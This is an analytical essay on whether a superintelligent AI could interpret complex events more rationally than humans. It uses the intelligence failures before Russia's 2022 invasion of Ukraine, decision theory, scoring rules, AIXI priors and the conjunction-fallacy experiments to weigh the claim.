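# Could a superintelligent system make sense of a complex world more rationally than humans?

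## The claim and the argument behind it

Some writers on AI risk argue that a sufficiently advanced machine would understand a complex world better than people do, partly because it would reason more rationally. People misread events, they say, because the human mind can take in only a small part of the evidence and interprets that part to fit what it already believes. Engineers need not build these faults into a machine. The claim matters for debates about catastrophic risk because a system that understood events better than any government could probably also plan better than any government, whatever its goals.

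Sense-making means building and revising an interpretation of a situation from incomplete and ambiguous information. A well-documented example is the months before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when several governments looked at much the same signs and came to opposite conclusions.

### An example: the signs of war in 2021

Russian troops began to gather along Ukraine's borders in September 2021, for the second time that year. Satellite images showed the troops and, according to War on the Rocks' *Intelligence and the War in Ukraine* (2022), the support units that an invading army needs to keep going. The distribution of medical supplies also worried US officials. The Taipei Times' *The Phone Call* (2026), which draws on interviews with more than 100 insiders, describes intercepted military messages as a further sign. None of the messages mentioned an invasion, but some concerned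 actions that made little sense without one. Nobody could dispute the build-up, but its purpose was less clear. *Ukraine and Intelligence Prebuttal*, a post-mortem from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the evidence as consistent with both a diplomatic war of nerves and a real invasion.

The American and British governments concluded that Putin would invade Ukraine, while the French, German and Ukrainian governments concluded that he was bluffing. A British defence intelligence official later attributed the disagreement to the question each side had started with. The sceptics had asked "Why would he?" and the British had asked "Why wouldn't he?"

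*Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* (Klein, Moon and Hoffman, 2006) offers a model that fits this episode closely. People trying to understand events start from some perspective, however thin, called a frame. It may be a story, a map or a script. The frame determines what counts as data, and the data in turn force changes in the frame. An analyst whose frame is "Russia is applying pressure" sees a tank column as a message to Kyiv, while one whose frame is "Russia is going to attack" sees it as preparation for the attack.

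When something does not fit, a person can question the frame and look for a better one, or keep it and explain the mismatch away. Polish intelligence had good sources in Belarus, where the troops who might attack Kyiv were mostly new recruits short of fuel and ammunition. The Poles kept their frame by concluding that this force was a distraction from a limited attack in the east. Germany kept its frame longest. According to Hvylya's *Eight Hours Before the Invasion, Germany's Spy Chief Flew Into Kyiv*, the Germans rejected the possibility of a full-scale attack on the capital in their assessments until the missiles landed, and Polish intelligence had to help get the German spy chief out of the city.

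Prediction is only one part of sensemaking. *A data-frame theory of sensemaking* (Klein, Phillips and colleagues, 2007) lists eight functions, including detecting a problem, forming an explanation and finding where action could make a difference. A mind could be good at some of these and poor at others.

The organisational theorist Karl Weick, who did much to establish the term, was thinking more of groups than of individuals. The American Evaluation Association (2025) summarises his idea as the way people interpret what is happening and decide what it means. Weick held that people seek a plausible account to act on more than an accurate one, and that their actions then change the situation they are interpreting. Both properties complicate any comparison with a machine. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, feared that public talk of war would cause a panic and bring the country down without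 a shot. His dismissal of the warnings was therefore partly a policy, and judging it only as a forecast misses part of its purpose.

The Americans and British were right that Russia would invade but wrong to assume it would win quickly. The Pentagon rebuffed a Ukrainian request for more and better weapons on that assumption. Washington's advantage over Berlin also came partly from better data, because the Americans often hid the origin of their most sensitive intelligence. Allies who remembered the false case for invading Iraq in 2003 had to decide whether to take the intelligence on trust.

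### Superintelligence, bias and noise

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguished three forms. A speed superintelligence can do everything a human mind can do, only much faster. Bostrom estimated that at ten thousand times human speed, it would read a book in seconds and write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds whose joint performance far exceeds that of any existing organisation. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and thinks vastly better, roughly as people think better than other animals.

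The definition refers to performance, so if interpreting complex situations is one of the domains of interest, a system that did not do it much better than people would not be a superintelligence. That would make the claim close to true by definition. It would still be an open question whether anyone could build a system that met the definition in this domain, and whether freedom from human bias would be the reason it did. A speed superintelligence modelled closely on a human mind might keep human biases, starting from "Why would he?" and quickly reaching the wrong answer.

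A cognitive bias is a systematic departure of judgment from a stated standard of good reasoning. Noise is unwanted scatter in judgments of the same case. Suppose five analysts read the same file, and files of this kind precede an attack half the time. If they put the chance of attack at 15, 20, 20, 20 and 25 per cent, they all underestimate the risk. If they say 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 per cent, they are right on average, but the warning a president receives depends on which analyst was on duty. Averaging many judgments reduces the scatter but not the shared error.

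Writers define bias differently. *The Human Governance Problem* (Atreides, 2023) defines it as any systematic deviation from strictly rational behaviour, including strong preferences. That definition is too broad here, because it would make anyone who cares a great deal about something a biased reasoner.

### Where the claim comes from

The idea of a machine that surpasses people in every intellectual activity goes back at least to the mathematician I. J. Good in 1965. Writers who drew on the psychology of judgment later added the emphasis on rationality. Luke Muehlhauser, who went on to lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explained the connection in a 2011 essay, *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. The laws of logic and probability theory describe how to reason for the best chance of true beliefs, and those of decision theory describe how to act for the best chance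 of getting what one wants. He defined a bias as a particular way of breaking one of these laws, and said his understanding of rationality was the main reason he took the problems of machine superintelligence seriously. The essay does not state the inference that if there are laws of thought and people are known to break them, it is possible to reason better than people do.

A year later Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon's *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* (2012) listed seven advantages that an AI might have over people. It could have more computing resources, faster internal communication and greater serial depth (longer chains of consecutive steps in the same time). People could copy it and edit it, and its copies could share one goal. The seventh advantage was improved rationality. The other six would make an AI formidable even if it had every human reasoning fault, so the case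 for powerful AI does not depend on the claim about bias. The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion* makes the case for an automated researcher by citing advantages of this kind, namely that it could work without sleep and copy itself.

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) sorts the advantages that digital minds might have over humans into hardware, self-improvement, cooperation and what he calls human handicaps. These handicaps include limited computation, faulty rules of thumb, a habit of imagining other minds as human ones, and reasoning that serves a person's social position. An upload, which is a human brain copied into software, would presumably begin with most of them, so running a mind on a computer would not by itself remove them.

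Marwala (2017), in *Rational Choice and Artificial Intelligence*, makes the claim about machines more ordinary than a superintelligence. He argues that a machine can combine text, pictures and figures to form better expectations of the future, and that optimisation algorithms can search far more options than a person can. He concludes that a machine's decisions are more rational than human ones, but not fully rational, because information is never complete and no search covers every option.

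Marwala's main illustration concerns war. A neural network learned to predict conflict between pairs of states from seven variables, such as distance, alliances, trade and relative strength. A search procedure then adjusted the variables that Marwala considered controllable until the network predicted peace. He reports that adjusting the democracy score alone would have avoided 90 per cent of 286 conflicts, and adjusting relative strength alone 99 per cent. These figures show how the network's output changes when its inputs change. They would support a conclusion about real wars only if the network had captured what causes war and not merely what accompanies it. States also cannot change their population or steel production at will. Marwala does not compare the system with human analysts on these cases, so the example gives little support to the claim that machines decide better.

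Atreides argues that laws, institutions and economies have grown faster than the human capacity to follow them. The 2022 US tariff schedule alone ran to 4,334 pages. When a problem exceeds what Atreides calls cognitive bandwidth, people fall back on mental shortcuts, which cause systematic errors. Adding committees and procedures to correct these errors makes the system more complex, which strains people's cognitive bandwidth further. Atreides concludes that governments need general AI whose capacity can grow with the problem.

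The mechanism is plausible, but one of the main examples does not illustrate it. Atreides points out that the south-western states have long allotted themselves more water from the Colorado River than flows through it. Anyone has the bandwidth to compare those two quantities. The states bargaining over shares had an incentive to favour a high estimate of the river's flow, and a cleverer adviser would not have changed what they wanted.

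### The four premises

Put together, these writings contain an argument that none of them states in quite this form:

1. Human judgment departs systematically from the right standard of reasoning.
2. A machine need not share these departures.
3. Without them, its picture of the world would be more consistent and more accurate.
4. A complex world leaves enough that is knowable for the difference to matter.

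The 2021 case gives some support to the premise about human judgment, because intelligence services had made a similar mistake before. The CIA's *President Nixon and the Role of Intelligence in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War* describes how the agency's analysts expected no Arab attack on Israel in October 1973. They thought Arab military weakness ruled it out and did not explore the possibility that leaders might risk defeat for political ends. Almost half a century later, European services reasoned that Vladimir Putin would not start a war he was likely to lose. But anyone who looks for surprise attacks will find analysts who did not expect them, so two failures cannot establish a systematic error without a count of the times the same reasoning worked. In April 2021, for example, Russian troops had also massed on the border and US intelligence had also been alarmed, but the exercises ended the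 day after a milder speech by Putin than expected, and a service that treated the build-up as a bluff would have seemed right.

The claim that a machine "need not" share human departures from rationality is only about what is possible. The machines that companies build may still share them, because a system that learns from human writing may learn human mistakes too. Even a machine that avoided them might have faults that no human has.

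The argument depends more on the step from freedom from bias to accuracy. Two analysts can both follow the probability calculus exactly and still disagree about whether to evacuate an embassy. If one starts with a 5 per cent chance of invasion and the other with 40 per cent, and both agree that the new evidence is five times as likely if an invasion is coming as if it is not, the first ends at about 21 per cent and the second at about 77 per cent. Much of the European position also rested on valid reasoning. If leaders avoid wars they expect to lose, and Putin expected to lose, then he would not attack. But the premise about Putin's expectations was false, since Russian estimates had only 10 per cent of Ukrainians fighting back.

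One could reply that they were biased in assuming Putin shared their view of Ukrainian resistance, and that a better reasoner would have allowed for the possibility that he was badly informed. Intelligence analysts call this bias mirror-imaging. The reply seems right, but it depends on what counts as rational. If every false assumption about another person counted as irrational, "more rational" would mean little more than "more often right".

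In December 2021 the Americans and British had a fairly clear idea of the war plan but no solid evidence that Putin had decided to carry it out. The CIA never established when he decided, though some of its analysts later settled on the first half of 2020 as most likely. If they are right, a better interpreter of the evidence could have inferred his decision sooner. If he was still undecided in December 2021, even a perfect interpreter could have given only a probability that he would go ahead.

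### A strong and a weak reading

The claim that a superintelligence would be more rational than humans can be read in two ways. On the strong reading, it would reason without error, and its beliefs would never conflict and would follow the evidence exactly. On the weak reading, it would make fewer errors than the best people and institutions. Marwala describes machines that are more rational than people but not fully rational, which fits the weak reading.

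The weak reading is enough for most arguments about risk, because those arguments concern relative advantage. Chess programs do not play perfectly, but no human champion can beat them. Similarly, a system that misjudged its opponents less often than they misjudged it could win most contests over money, influence or territory despite making many mistakes. The strong reading would matter for a proposal to let a machine make decisions unchecked, because that proposal depends on assurance that the machine would make no errors for a check to catch.

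"The best people and institutions" is still a demanding comparison. The benchmark for 2021 is the CIA and MI6, with their satellites and intercepts. But institutions can also perform worse than the people in them. Jones (2026) argues in *Out of the Shadows*, a US Army War College monograph, that warning intelligence helps only if it persuades the decision-maker to act. It persuaded President Biden, but one US official recalled that in Kyiv the political leadership refused to accept it until the end, even though the intelligence leaders were coming round in the final weeks. A single system that both interpreted the intelligence and made the decisions would not have to persuade a separate decision-maker, which could make it more effective than a government whose best analysts understood the situation equally well.

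## What "rational" means when two minds are compared

Whether a machine would be more rational than a person depends on the standard of rationality. A forecaster with consistent beliefs could still be wrong about nearly everything, and a nurse could make excellent decisions using rules that aren't in any probability textbook.

### Beliefs and goals

Philosophers and psychologists separate epistemic rationality, which is about forming true beliefs, from instrumental rationality, which is about achieving one's goals. Muehlhauser gives instrumental rationality a kind of priority in *From Skepticism to Technical Rationality*. He argues that true beliefs matter because they help people get what they want, and that someone can spend too much time improving their beliefs.

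The two came apart in Kyiv before the invasion, where Zelensky's dismissal of the warnings was a poor forecast but perhaps a defensible policy.

The claim that a superintelligence would make better sense of the world is epistemic. Arguments about catastrophic risk are mostly instrumental, because a system becomes dangerous through what it can achieve. Better beliefs usually help a system achieve more, but one with mediocre beliefs and vast resources might achieve more than a well-informed one with no resources. Instrumental comparisons also need a fixed goal, because if a machine and a government have different goals, their success can't be measured on a single scale.

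Researchers have judged reasoning by at least four standards: coherence, accuracy, resource rationality and ecological rationality. These can rank the same two minds differently.

### Coherence

A mind is coherent when its beliefs or preferences are consistent with one another under the rules of logic, probability or choice. The classic argument for coherent beliefs uses bets. Suppose a woman is 60 per cent sure that it will rain tomorrow and also 60 per cent sure that it will not. If she treats these numbers as fair prices, she will pay 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it rains, and another 0.60 for a bet that returns 1 if it stays dry. She has then spent 1.20, and because exactly one of the bets will return 1, she loses 0.20 whether or not it rains.

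A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Suppose a bettor prices two bets, exactly one of which will pay 1, at 0.30 and 0.60. A bookmaker can buy both from her for 0.90 and collect 1. If her prices add up to more than 1, he can profit by selling her both bets instead. Only prices that add up to exactly 1 prevent a guaranteed profit for him.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* traces the idea to Frank Ramsey, who mentioned it only in passing, and philosophers still dispute what it shows. In practice, the woman could refuse to bet, or never meet a bookmaker who knew her prices. On a more modest interpretation, the loss exposes a conflict already present in her beliefs. The two bets together are worth exactly 1, but she values them at 1.20.

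Testing for coherence can therefore reveal a fault that a person has and a machine lacks, but it does not show whether either one's beliefs are right. The two analysts who initially put the chance of invasion at 5 per cent and 40 per cent were equally coherent. Coherence is also easier for a mind with few opinions, since a program that has beliefs only about a single coin has little to contradict. Anyone comparing two minds by counting contradictions would have to ask both the same questions.

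### Accuracy

Accuracy is how close beliefs are to the truth. A common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Adding the scores for the belief that an event will happen and the belief that it will not gives a score for the pair.

| Belief that it will happen / that it will not | Coherent? | Score if it does not happen | Score if it happens |
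|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 / 0.1 | Yes | 1.62 | 0.02 |
| 0.3 / 0.6 | No | 0.25 | 0.85 |
| 0.35 / 0.65 | Yes | 0.245 | 0.845 |

If the event does not happen, the coherent pair 0.9/0.1 scores (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62. The incoherent pair 0.3/0.6 scores 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25, which is far better because a lower score means less error. So a coherent mind can be much less accurate than an incoherent one.

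Assigning probabilities of 0.35 to an event and 0.65 to its negation is more accurate than assigning 0.3 and 0.6, whether or not the event happens. Adding 0.05 to each number makes the pair coherent, because the two now sum to 1, and improves the Brier score by 0.005 in both cases. More generally, for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a better Brier score in every possible case. The philosopher James Joyce published an argument of this kind in 1998. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* explains that such arguments differ from Dutch book arguments because they appeal to the quality of the beliefs themselves and not to the results of acting on them.

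The proof depends on how one measures error. If the score were the plain difference instead of its square, the pairs 0.35/0.65 and 0.3/0.6 would tie, at 0.7 if the event did not happen and at 1.3 if it did. Defenders of the argument can answer that the plain difference is a bad score because it rewards misreporting. A forecaster who believed an event 60 per cent likely would expect to do best by claiming to be certain of it. A score is called strictly proper if a forecaster can expect to minimise it only by reporting what she believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms*, strictly proper scores are now the usual choice.

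Even if the argument is right, the guaranteed gain from coherence in this example is tiny compared with the gain from better information or a better starting estimate. This limits how far we can infer accuracy from freedom from bias. Repairing contradictions will make a forecaster a little more accurate, but it cannot determine which of many coherent views she should hold.

Accuracy ranks two minds directly if they answer the same list of questions, but a single question is not enough. An analyst who gave the February 2022 invasion a 5 per cent chance would score about 0.90, and one who gave it 40 per cent would score 0.36, where lower is better. In April 2021, when the troops went home, the same two forecasts would have scored 0.0025 and 0.16, reversing the order. A score also covers only questions that somebody has thought to ask. Klein and colleagues count noticing a problem as part of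 sensemaking, and no list of questions written in advance tests that.

### Limited resources and particular environments

Herbert Simon argued in 1955 that human powers of computation and prediction fall far short of what ideal theories of choice require, an idea later called bounded rationality. In 1995, Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian turned this idea into a precise standard for machines, which they called bounded optimality. An agent is bounded optimal if it runs the program with the best expected results in its environment, out of all the programs its hardware could run. The standard applies to the program as a whole, so a bounded optimal program might sometimes make a poor decision, because checking every decision would worsen its overall results more than the mistakes do.

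The psychologists Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have applied the same reasoning to people. They use the term "resource rationality" for making the best use of limited time, memory and computation. For example, someone who estimates an unknown date by starting from a familiar one usually adjusts too little. This apparent bias may be the best policy if each further adjustment removes less error than the one before and takes effort that could be used elsewhere.

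Resource rationality compares each mind with the best it could do, so it can favour the less accurate one. For example, an analyst might have an average Brier score of 0.20 (lower is better) when the best possible use of her brain would give 0.19, while a machine scores 0.10 when its hardware would allow 0.05. The analyst makes better use of what she has, but the machine is still more accurate, and an opponent would have to worry about its accuracy.

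Some economists would not count computing power as intelligence. Dominitz and Manski (2025), in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, point out that people have long used machines to extend their ability to calculate, and that nobody thinks an abacus is more intelligent than its user. This seems reasonable as a point about the word "intelligence", but it has less force against the argument about risk, because a speed superintelligence in Bostrom's sense could be formidable even though its whole advantage would come from faster computation.

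Ecological rationality, a term associated with the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, is how well a method fits the environment where it is used. For example, a fielder can catch a high ball without calculating its path. He fixes his eyes on the ball and runs so that the angle of his gaze stays constant, which brings him to where it lands. The rule leaves out wind, spin and speed, and it works because of how balls fly. In some settings, a simple rule even predicts better than a complex model.

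On this view, whether a method is rational depends on where it is used. The rule that leaders do not start wars they are likely to lose may help an analyst when leaders are well informed, but mislead the analyst when subordinates tell leaders what they want to hear. A machine could therefore outperform people in one environment and do worse than them in another. To outperform people consistently, a superintelligence would need either methods that work almost everywhere or an unusual ability to tell which method suits the case.

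### Why ideal reasoners can disagree

We can't simply rank people and machines by how close they come to a perfect reasoner, because theories of ideal reasoning leave several choices open.

The largest is the prior, the set of probabilities that a reasoner holds before seeing any evidence. Shared evidence usually brings reasoners with different priors closer together. After three independent pieces of evidence, each five times as likely if an invasion is coming as if it is not, the analyst who started at 5 per cent would reach about 87 per cent and the one who started at 40 per cent would reach about 99 per cent. But rare events leave little evidence that strong, and the analysts would also have to agree on how strong each piece was.

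Ray Solomonoff proposed a universal prior in the 1960s. It treats every possible explanation of the data as a computer program and gives a program of L bits a weight of 2 to the power −L, so each extra bit halves the weight. A program's length depends on the machine that runs it, in this case an idealised computer called a universal Turing machine. If a computable rule generates a sequence of bits, the length of the shortest program for that sequence limits the number of prediction mistakes, and choosing a different machine changes that limit only by a constant. The constant can be large. If every program on the chosen machine is more than a thousand bits long, this result does not guarantee fewer than a thousand mistakes.

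Marcus Hutter extended the idea from prediction to action in 2000. His theoretical agent, AIXI, considers all computable environments, weights them by a universal prior and takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No real computer could run it, but it has served as a formal model of perfect intelligence. Leike and Hutter (2015) showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI's behaviour depends drastically on the prior.

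One of their examples is the dogmatic prior. For any policy a computer could follow, even a foolish one, such a prior gives high weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives it zero reward forever after the first deviation. While the agent follows the policy, it sees the same things it would see without the punishment, so it never gets evidence that the punishment isn't real. It will deviate only when it expects almost no reward from following the policy. If AIXI has this prior and earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly, and the policy gets every third bit right, AIXI will keep getting only a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half.

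Leike and Hutter also construct an indifference prior for an agent with a finite lifetime. They alter the reference machine so that the opening bits of each program scramble the agent's actions. Every scrambling is equally likely, so all actions have the same expected results. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a prior that stops a computable variant of AIXI from taking any action.

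These results also affect attempts to measure people and machines on one scale. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its expected reward across all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest possible score if the test uses AIXI's own prior. Under other priors, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. The choice of reference machine determines the prior, so it can also determine which agent scores higher.

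Nobody would choose a dogmatic prior on purpose. Leike and Hutter call the machines behind these examples unnatural, but they note that no one has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. Part of the problem is that AIXI doesn't explore enough, so it learns to predict the results of what it does but not of what it never tries. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions a remedy called Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its current probability, and acts for a while as though it were true. Exploration can also be dangerous, and Leike and Hutter describe an exploring agent that must take actions it knows are very likely to have extremely bad results.

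Another difficulty is that standard probability theory requires an ideal reasoner to be certain of every logical and mathematical truth. If asked whether a particular hundred-digit number is prime, the ideal reasoner must immediately assign a probability of 0 or 1. A real reasoner that has not yet run a test might sensibly say 1 in 230, roughly the share of primes among numbers of that size. This answer is incoherent by the ideal standard, even though it makes the best use of what the reasoner knows.

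In 2016 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a standard for this situation, called logical induction. It treats a reasoner's probabilities for mathematical statements as prices in a market. A reasoner meets the standard if no trader using an efficient computer program can make unlimited profits from those prices while risking only a limited amount. The researchers proved that an algorithm can meet this standard and that the algorithm's beliefs become coherent in the limit. But the standard only loosely constrains a reasoner's beliefs at any particular moment, and two reasoners that both satisfy it can disagree for an arbitrarily long time.

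Even reasoners who agreed on all the facts might differ about what to do. Dominitz and Manski describe the usual procedure in decision theory. The decision-maker lists the possible actions and states of the world, then discards any action if another does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. Several actions normally remain, and theorists have proposed different rules for choosing among them. The table gives made-up values for an embassy that fears an invasion.

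| Action | Value if invasion | Value if no invasion | Worst value | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep all staff | 0 | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Keep a small team | 40 | 85 | 40 | 15 |
| Evacuate | 50 | 60 | 50 | 40 |

An ambassador who follows Bayesian decision theory assigns a probability to invasion and chooses the action with the highest average value. If the probability is 10 per cent, she keeps all the staff, for an average of 90. Under the maximin rule, she would choose the action with the best worst case, which is evacuation. Under the minimax-regret rule, she would work out how far each action could fall short of the best one in hindsight and choose the action whose largest shortfall is smallest, which is keeping the small team.

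Dominitz and Manski stress that decision theory does not rank these rules by intelligence. They would judge intelligence by how realistic the list of states is. A list is realistic if it leaves out states that credible evidence excludes and does not depend on certainty that nobody has. They admit that "credible" and "realistic" are vague.

Dominitz and Manski's main example is missing data. About 67 per cent of households responded to the main US labour survey in July 2025. If 10 per cent of those who responded had some characteristic, the share among all sampled households could be anywhere from about 7 to 40 per cent, because nothing is known about the rest. A larger survey with the same response rate would not narrow the range. Only a different kind of data or an assumption about the missing households could narrow it, and experts disagree about which assumptions to accept. Dominitz and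 Manski see no sign that AI systems based on current machine learning will do better than people at this.

This is a warning against assuming that more intelligence always means less uncertainty, but it does not show that all reasoners are equal. A more capable system might find new data, or know enough about why people ignore surveys to defend a stronger assumption. Once the outcomes are known, one can still count how often each decision-maker did well.

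### Would a capable machine have to be coherent?

Many writers on AI risk expect advanced machines to be coherent because incoherent choices waste resources. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives the basic argument in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017). Suppose a man prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion. He is about to get a slice of mushroom but pays a penny to switch to pineapple. He then accepts a free swap to onion, and another to mushroom. He ends up with the slice he started with and one penny less. Economists call such a sequence of trades a money pump.

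Inconsistent choices can be wasteful even when no adversary exploits them. Yudkowsky also describes a hospital administrator with a limited budget who wants only to save lives. If he spends $1,000,000 on a liver transplant that saves one life and turns down a $100,000 dialysis machine that saves three, he could have saved more lives with less money. Unless his choices imply a roughly consistent price per life, he could save more people by spending the same budget differently.

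The general argument is that an agent will sometimes choose a dominated strategy unless it acts as if it were maximising expected utility. A dominated strategy is worse than another available strategy in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Expected utility is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Advanced machines would avoid dominated strategies, the argument goes, so they would behave like maximisers of expected utility.

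The philosopher Elliott Thornley objects in *There are no coherence theorems* that none of the theorems usually cited proves this. The best known, by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, shows that an agent can be described as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences satisfy four axioms. Exploitation plays no part in that theorem. The Dutch book argument does involve exploitation, but it constrains beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem assumes that the agent can compare all its options.

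Thornley focuses on that last assumption, known as completeness. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may not prefer either one to the other. If she were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer the egg. If she still has no preference with the dollar added, her preferences have a gap, and no utility function can represent them.

She can have such gaps and still avoid a money pump by never accepting anything worse than an option she has already turned down. If she gave up the egg and a dollar for the album, and then the album for the egg alone, she would lose a dollar. Under this rule she keeps the album, because she has already turned down the egg with the dollar. She has not acted against any of her preferences, and the gap remains. Thornley's proof assumes that she knows which trades are coming, can reason backwards from them,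 and has no circular preferences. *Let's look for coherence theorems* states the disputed claim more formally and also finds it false in general.

Capable systems may still be exploitable in some ways, as organisations under strong competitive pressure are. Suppose one minister in a cabinet prefers sanctions to weapons and weapons to talks, another prefers weapons to talks and talks to sanctions, and a third prefers talks to sanctions and sanctions to weapons. A majority will then prefer sanctions to weapons, weapons to talks, and talks to sanctions. Governments that vote this way survive, presumably because rivals seldom get to offer them the series of trades that would exploit this cycle. Rivals find it easier to use threats, lies or better information, and perfectly consistent preferences don't protect against those. Engineers might therefore make a system more competent by improving its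 knowledge than by removing its last inconsistencies.

The hospital example limits this objection, because waste does harm even when nobody exploits it. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* argues that there is pressure towards such behavior, not that it is inevitable, and this seems to be the most that the argument can support. Designers and competition will probably push systems towards coherence in the situations the systems often meet, where inconsistency does a lot of harm. The systems could still be quite incoherent elsewhere.

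It is also hard to say what coherent behaviour looks like from outside. A traveller who pays to fly abroad and back ends up where she started with less money, but the airline has not exploited her, because she wanted the trip. Similarly, one can describe any behaviour as maximising a utility function that values exactly that behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* makes this point and adds that coherence arguments apply only to things whose choices might frustrate their own preferences.

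Even if the exploitation argument succeeded completely, it would do little to settle who understands the world better, because a paperclip manufacturer with perfectly consistent preferences can still be badly mistaken about the price of steel.

### Errors that nobody can predict

Yudkowsky has proposed a standard that compares an agent with a particular observer rather than with an ideal reasoner. According to Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an agent is efficient relative to you, in some domain, if it never makes a real error that you could systematically predict. An efficient agent might not know how many hydrogen atoms are in a star, but you could not predict that its estimate would be 10 per cent too high, because the agent could use the same reasoning and would already have corrected the estimate.

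Share prices are the usual analogy. A large company's share price often proves wrong in hindsight, yet hardly anyone can reliably say today whether it is too high or too low. Similarly, an agent is instrumentally efficient relative to you if you cannot think of a better way for it to reach its goals. When a modern chess program makes a move that looks foolish to an ordinary player, the player should conclude that he has missed something. Yudkowsky did not think that chess programs had reached this standard relative to all human players, and he knew of no agent that had reached it outside very limited domains. He thought corporations plainly had not, since a company's share price often jumps when it abandons a mistake that investors had recognised for years.

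Efficiency is a stricter standard than greater accuracy. Suppose a system forecasts wars better than any analyst but regularly overestimates the chance that a ceasefire will hold. An analyst who knows this can lower those forecasts and do better than the system alone. The system is more accurate than she is, but it isn't efficient relative to her. People have nothing left to contribute to the forecast only when none of their corrections would improve it.

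A commenter on Arbital's page tries to prove that any superintelligence would be efficient. The commenter argues that it would correct every bias it knew of and predict its own errors better than people could, so people could not find a bias it had missed. The argument's weak point is its assumption that knowing about a bias is enough to remove it. Intelligence analysts know about mirror-imaging, the assumption that other people think as they do, but they still do it. A machine might have better access to its own workings, but someone would have to demonstrate that further capability.

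Another commenter objects that hardly any argument about risk needs to assume efficiency. A system could be dangerous because it is much better than people at some things, even if it makes mistakes at others that a child could spot. Yudkowsky concedes that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires. He defends it mainly as an answer to people who predict that a very capable machine will fail in some obvious way. That answer works well, provided the machine really is that capable.

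### What a fair comparison needs

The best standard for comparing how well humans and a superintelligent system make sense of the world is their accuracy on the same questions. Whether their errors are predictable is a useful further test. Scores alone are not enough, because the design of the comparison can determine which side does better.

To compare how rational two minds are, both need the same information. Washington anticipated Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine better than Berlin did partly because it had seen more evidence. A machine with access to intercepts would likewise have an advantage over a newspaper reader, even if it reasoned no better. Each side could instead gather its own evidence, since finding evidence is part of sensemaking, but the result would then partly reflect who had access to sources such as satellites.

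A comparison also has to disclose each side's budget. For people, this includes hours, staff and tools. For a machine, it includes computing time, money and the number of attempts someone chooses from or averages to get the answer. An average of a hundred machine forecasts should be compared with an average of many human ones, or at least the report should mention the difference. It also matters whether the people may use software, since analysts normally do.

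Finally, "humans" is too vague a term for this comparison. It could mean a random member of the public, a specialist, a person with a proven forecasting record, or a whole agency. A finding that a system outperformed a typical analyst working alone for an afternoon would be useful, but it would not show that the system could outperform the CIA.

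## How far human judgment falls short

The case that a machine could be more rational than humans assumes that human judgment departs systematically from the right standard of reasoning. Evidence on this comes from psychologists, who have asked people questions to which some answers must be wrong, and from statisticians, who have compared experts' predictions with those of simple formulas.

### Errors about probability

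The most famous of these questions concerns an invented woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) described her as 31, single, outspoken and very bright, a philosophy graduate who as a student had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear protests. They asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable: that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and an active feminist. The second answer was chosen by 85 per cent, but it can't be right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman called this mistake the conjunction fallacy and argued that people judge how well a description fits Linda when they should judge how many ways it could be true. When they left out the character sketch and called her only a 31-year-old woman, almost nobody made the mistake.

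Training in statistics helped only when the comparison was obvious. When the two statements were rated directly, 36 per cent of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses made the error. When the same statements appeared in a list of eight, 85 per cent of doctoral students in decision science ranked them the wrong way round, as did 89 per cent of undergraduates with no training in statistics.

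People also made this mistake in subjects they knew well. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 hospital doctors short case histories and asked them to rank possible symptoms by likelihood. One patient had a blood clot in her lungs, which often causes shortness of breath and very rarely causes partial paralysis. Across five such cases, an average of 91 per cent of the doctors ranked the common and rare symptoms together as more likely than the rare symptom alone, even though two symptoms together can't be more likely than either one alone.

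The study also included 115 people at a forecasting congress in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983, and their average was 0.14 per cent. Another group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension. Their average was 0.47 per cent, more than three times as high, even though a suspension following an invasion cannot be more likely than a suspension for any reason. Intelligence services routinely write such scenarios, and a detailed account of how an attack would unfold can make the attack seem more probable than it is.

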